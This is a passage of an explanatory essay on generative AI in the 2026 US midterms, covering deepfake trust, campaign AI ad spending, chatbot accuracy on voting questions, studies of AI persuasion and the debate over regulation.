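However, awareness of deepfakes alone does not seem to be enough to weaken trust in real evidence. More people had heard of deepfakes by the second of Schiff and colleagues' video experiments, but telling them how hard it is to know what is true still did not help a politician caught on video. Saying nothing about deepfakes would also leave people unprepared when they encounter one.

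The effect of a warning probably depends on what it says. A general message that nothing can be trusted makes people doubt true and false recordings alike, while a fact-check can show that a particular recording is real. Barari and colleagues found that even general advice meant to help, such as information about deepfakes or a prompt to think about accuracy, reduced people's mistakes only sometimes and only somewhat.

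Digital signatures could help prove that a recording is authentic before anyone disputes it. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that once most genuine recordings are signed, people will have more reason to doubt unsigned ones, including real footage that a bystander shot on an old phone.

Harbath's remark that AI was not as bad as feared may have helped protect trust in real evidence a little, because people who think fakes are rare have less reason to believe a politician who calls a real recording a deepfake.

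## Her warning against complacency after 2024

In the October 2024 post where she judged AI less bad than feared, Harbath also worried that people would decide it was harmless and "drop the ball going into 2026 and 2028". She warned that preparation would slacken, that campaigns would use AI more and would need guardrails, and that AI would increasingly select the information people see. The US midterms of 3 November 2026 are a first test of each of these claims.

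Linzer and Harper (2025) shared Harbath's worry. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, they agreed that generative AI had not caused the catastrophe some people feared in 2024, but wrote that this success "should not be mistaken for stability".

### What Harbath said in 2026

Early in 2026, before the first primaries, Harbath wrote a newsletter series on how technology and media companies were approaching the midterms. She had noticed a passage in an OpenAI newsletter about how the company's election policies might have to change along with its tools. In Anchor Change's *Coming this week*, she told subscribers that platforms were already making their 2026 decisions, even if they would not announce them for months, and that "the playbook from 2020 won't work".

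Harbath produced twelve pieces in one week with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude drafted the closing piece from her notes, and she edited and fact-checked it, so the forecasts are hers but some of the wording may be Claude's.

In that piece, Anchor Change describes the midterms as the testing ground for 2028. Harbath bet that by the end of 2026 some campaign would use AI to reach voters in a new way, and that others would copy it. By 2028, she expected campaigns without a sophisticated AI strategy to be at a "massive disadvantage". None of her bets was about deepfakes. She also conceded that campaigns had been trying video games since 2008 and still did not know whether that worked.

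Her memoir, *Disrupting Politics* (Harbath, 2026), followed in October. The publisher's page lists the dismantling of integrity teams, the staff who limit abuse on a platform, among its subjects. Soon after the midterms, she told Hendrix that well-meant decisions can look very different five, ten or twenty years later, and that people making decisions about AI now don't know how those will look in the future. The same applies to judgments about elections, including her own about 2024.

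The evidence on whether her three claims came true is other people's.

### Whether preparation slackened

The federal government did much less to protect the 2026 election than it had for earlier ones. After Russia's attempts to get into election systems in 2016, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave local officials training and free services, and a separate centre let officials, companies and national security staff share information about threats. In an August interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Larry Norden of the Brennan Center said that much of this had been "ripped out" in the past year and a half. He added that many election officials would now refuse federal help even if Congress paid for it, because they no longer trusted the federal government.

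*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reported in October that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners was weakening.

Defences did weaken, as Harbath had feared, but probably not because of complacency about AI. Norden blamed the Trump administration, which he said was itself spreading falsehoods about elections. He did not suggest that anyone had cut the programmes because deepfakes had done little harm in 2024.

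Elsewhere people were still preparing. At a conference in Chicago, Hendrix had heard state election administrators more or less agree that the states had picked up the pieces, through "Herculean efforts", and were ready. OpenAI reported in October that it had stopped an Iranian influence operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 news stories for them. A researcher quoted by Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, said legitimate outlets had published some of the copy before OpenAI caught the operation. By election day the leading AI companies had opened election war rooms. Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, called this an old playbook and asked whether it was working.

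The companies' safeguards were uneven. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently challenged election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Follow-up tests in October again found significant flaws. Communication was another weakness. Days before the vote, Isabel Linzer told a meeting at Georgetown University that there was a sizable gap between AI companies and election officials, who often lacked access to useful tools or the time and skills to use them. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises the discussion.

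The R Street Institute thought the alarm excessive, but its work offers a good argument for Harbath's warning. It attributed the lack of damage in 2024 partly to preparation: companies had enforced limits on their tools, voters had heard plenty of warnings, and officials were ready to respond. When a fake video of an election worker destroying ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, circulated that October, the county and the police quickly exposed it. If such readiness helped, the lack of damage is no reason to give it up. But deepfakes would have struggled to persuade many voters anyway, so nobody can say how much difference preparation made.

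### How campaigns used AI

Harbath's claim that campaigns would use AI more has held up best. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, kept a running count of AI advertisements during the 2026 campaign. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) gives the September total. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports the October total alongside the 2024 figure. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), published after the vote, gives a higher estimate and credits the fact-checking journalist Loreben Tuquero.

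| Period or date of report | AI advertisements found | Spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 election cycle | Not given | $50,000 | Xinhua |
| 4 September 2026 | At least 164 | At least $80 million | Wesleyan Media Project |
| October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | Xinhua |
| 12 November 2026 | Not given | $187 million | Deck |

The project counts advertisements "generated or enhanced" with AI, and *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) describes the 220 as made at least in part with AI tools. An advertisement with an AI-made background could therefore count as much as one with an invented speech, so the $137 million is not an estimate of spending on deepfakes. It also mostly reflects what campaigns paid to show the advertisements, about $620,000 each on average. Making them may have cost very little.

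The project called its October total "almost certainly" too low, because AI is hard to detect. The 2024 figure may be too low for the same reason, which would exaggerate the increase. But even if campaigns had spent $5 million in 2024, a hundred times what the project found, the November total would still be 37 times larger.

Walker (2026) reports in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* that Republican candidates and their allies had produced more than 80% of the AI-generated advertisements by October, and Deck puts the final share at 90%. In one, Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, walks beside New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and tells him "don't say affordable". Neither the walk nor the remark happened, but the advertisement carried no disclaimer. Another shows a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton,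 above the words "Clinton Lover. Trump Hater." Viewers could easily take that one as mockery, whereas the Hochul advertisement attributes an invented quote to a real politician.

Campaigns also experimented with AI text messages to hear from more voters than before, and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. In *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, Bayar (2026) warns that the chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse. Staff can approve an advertisement before it runs, but a chatbot composes a new answer for each voter. Journalists and rival campaigns are also much less likely to see a false promise in a private text conversation than one on television.

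This may be the start of the breakthrough Harbath bet on, but it does not yet look like one. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists told NPR after the election that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertisements and had a lot left to try.

### Whether AI changed the midterm results

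NPR concluded that the AI advertisements had not swayed voters, as the title of Javaid's report indicates. The results show no sign of a large effect. Republicans paid for most of the advertisements and lost heavily up and down the ballot. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas.

The losses do not prove that the advertisements failed. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements, or some of them might have backfired. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see the advertisements, and ideally also voters who saw an ordinary attack advertisement with the same message. Without that last group, they could not tell whether any effect came from the use of AI or from the attack itself.

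Still, the earlier experiments on campaign advertising found average effects close to zero, so using AI to make the advertisements was unlikely to change many votes. On the evidence so far, campaigns adopted AI very quickly between 2024 and 2026 without any visible effect on who won.

### AI as a source of election information

Harbath's forecast about information does not depend on fakes, because if people get their news through AI, it influences which facts and candidates they hear about even when all its answers are true. In her 2026 series, she noted that AI summaries were replacing links in Google and Bing searches and that ChatGPT was replacing Google for some questions.

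Estimates of how many voters use AI for election information depend on what is counted. A Pew Research Center survey published in October 2026, cited by Bode and Groome, found that only 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the election. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, reported by Xinhua, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election details through an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source.

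The surveys asked different questions, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap makes sense. People choose to open a chatbot, but a search engine may show them an AI summary above the links unasked. Many may therefore be getting election information from a source they would not call trustworthy. This supports Harbath's forecast better than the 8% figure suggests.

Jonathan Nagler of New York University examined conversations with Grok and ChatGPT and told the Georgetown meeting that between 5% and 18% of the queries in his data were political. People asked for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than they asked whom to vote for.

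Kevin Greene of Princeton found that for most questions about when, where and how to vote, and who was eligible, about 92% to 95% of answers were accurate. The remaining errors still matter, because a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting. Answers in Spanish were consistently less accurate than those in English or Chinese.

The sources that AI models use can also matter. Higher Ground Labs, which invests in campaign technology, tracked what AI models said about candidates in California's primary. *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief* (2026) reports that models which searched the web picked up breaking news within hours. Models relying on their training data sometimes discussed a candidate's 2020 presidential run but had no information that he was now running for governor. The models relied heavily on local non-profit newsrooms, and Facebook was among the most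 cited sites. They constantly cited the state's official page of candidate statements, although only one of the four candidates for governor that Higher Ground Labs tracked had submitted a statement.

Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched a platform that tracks what AI models say about candidates and recommends ways to influence it. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," said Eric Wilson, who runs the Center for Campaign Innovation on the right. Organisations that offer this kind of service or research have an interest in making AI answers sound decisive, and nobody has shown that a better answer from a chatbot won a candidate any votes in 2026.

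### What happens when a chatbot argues for a candidate

Two large studies published in December 2025 tested AI persuasion, which is more forceful than selecting information. In the Nature paper *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk during the 2024 campaign with an AI model randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. These shifts are small but larger than those typically found for video advertisements. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

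In the *Science* paper *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 models persuaded nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

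This last study bears on a common prediction about 2028. Javaid (2026) reports in *Postmortem of AI ads* that the data AI companies gathered in 2026 will help them aim future advertisements at "hyper-specific audiences". Such data may help a campaign find the right people, but Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that rewriting the argument for each person would add little.

The main difference between these experiments and a real campaign is that researchers paid people to have the conversation. A campaign has to persuade busy voters to reply to a text message and keep replying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign texts 200,000 undecided voters and 3% of them, or 6,000 people, stay for a full conversation. If the conversation changes the vote of 3% of those, 180 voters switch and the margin moves by 360 votes. That could decide a council race but very few Senate races,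 and the other side can use chatbots too.

A firm Trump supporter can also move a few points toward Harris on a scale and still vote for Trump. The experiments show that AI can persuade people who listen to it, but not that campaigns can get enough people to listen, and the 2026 results show no sign that any campaign did.

### The dispute over rules

Harbath calls for guardrails, but Calvet-Bademunt (2025) argues in *The AI Election Panic*, on free speech grounds, that fear of AI had already produced too many rules. By March 2025, California, Minnesota and Texas had banned election deepfakes in some circumstances. Minnesota's law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake before an election with intent to "injure" a candidate or "influence" the result, which is also the purpose of much ordinary political speech. Such laws often make no exception for satire. A federal judge blocked a California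 law, likening it to "a hammer instead of a scalpel".

Calvet-Bademunt also argues that the quiet of 2024 cannot be credited to the laws, because the EU's AI Act was not yet in effect and many US states had no relevant rules. The R Street Institute counted 20 states with laws on AI in political communications, 15 of which had acted in 2024, and found no documented case of enforcement. In Indiana, Mike Braun's campaign for governor ran an advertisement with a manipulated image of his opponent's rally but without the disclaimer state law required. The campaign later added the disclaimer and kept running the advertisement without penalty. The institute advised states to reconsider, or wait for more research, before restricting more speech.

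This remains a strong case against broad bans after the midterms, since there is still no evidence that deepfakes decide elections. It is a weaker case against all rules, because Hochul has reason to object to being given words she never said even if they lost her no votes. Calvet-Bademunt points out that defamation and fraud laws already exist, but a lawsuit can easily last longer than a campaign.

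Guardrails on campaigns would at least apply to American candidates and their treasurers, whom regulators can identify. Candidates also have reputations to protect, whereas foreign operatives can ignore a state disclosure law, as the R Street Institute notes. The guardrails would also fill a gap, since more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the missing disclosures to the patchwork of state laws. No federal law governs the use of AI in elections.

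A modest set of rules might require campaigns to disclose when they have invented a real person's words or actions, to tell voters when they are texting with a chatbot, and to honor what the chatbot promises. These rules would restrict much less speech than a ban, although Calvet-Bademunt warns that even compulsory labels raise constitutional concerns. They would not stop much deception. Harbath said in early 2024 that many people don't read labels. Researchers might benefit most clearly, because they could count AI advertisements from campaigns' own disclosures instead of searching for them by hand.
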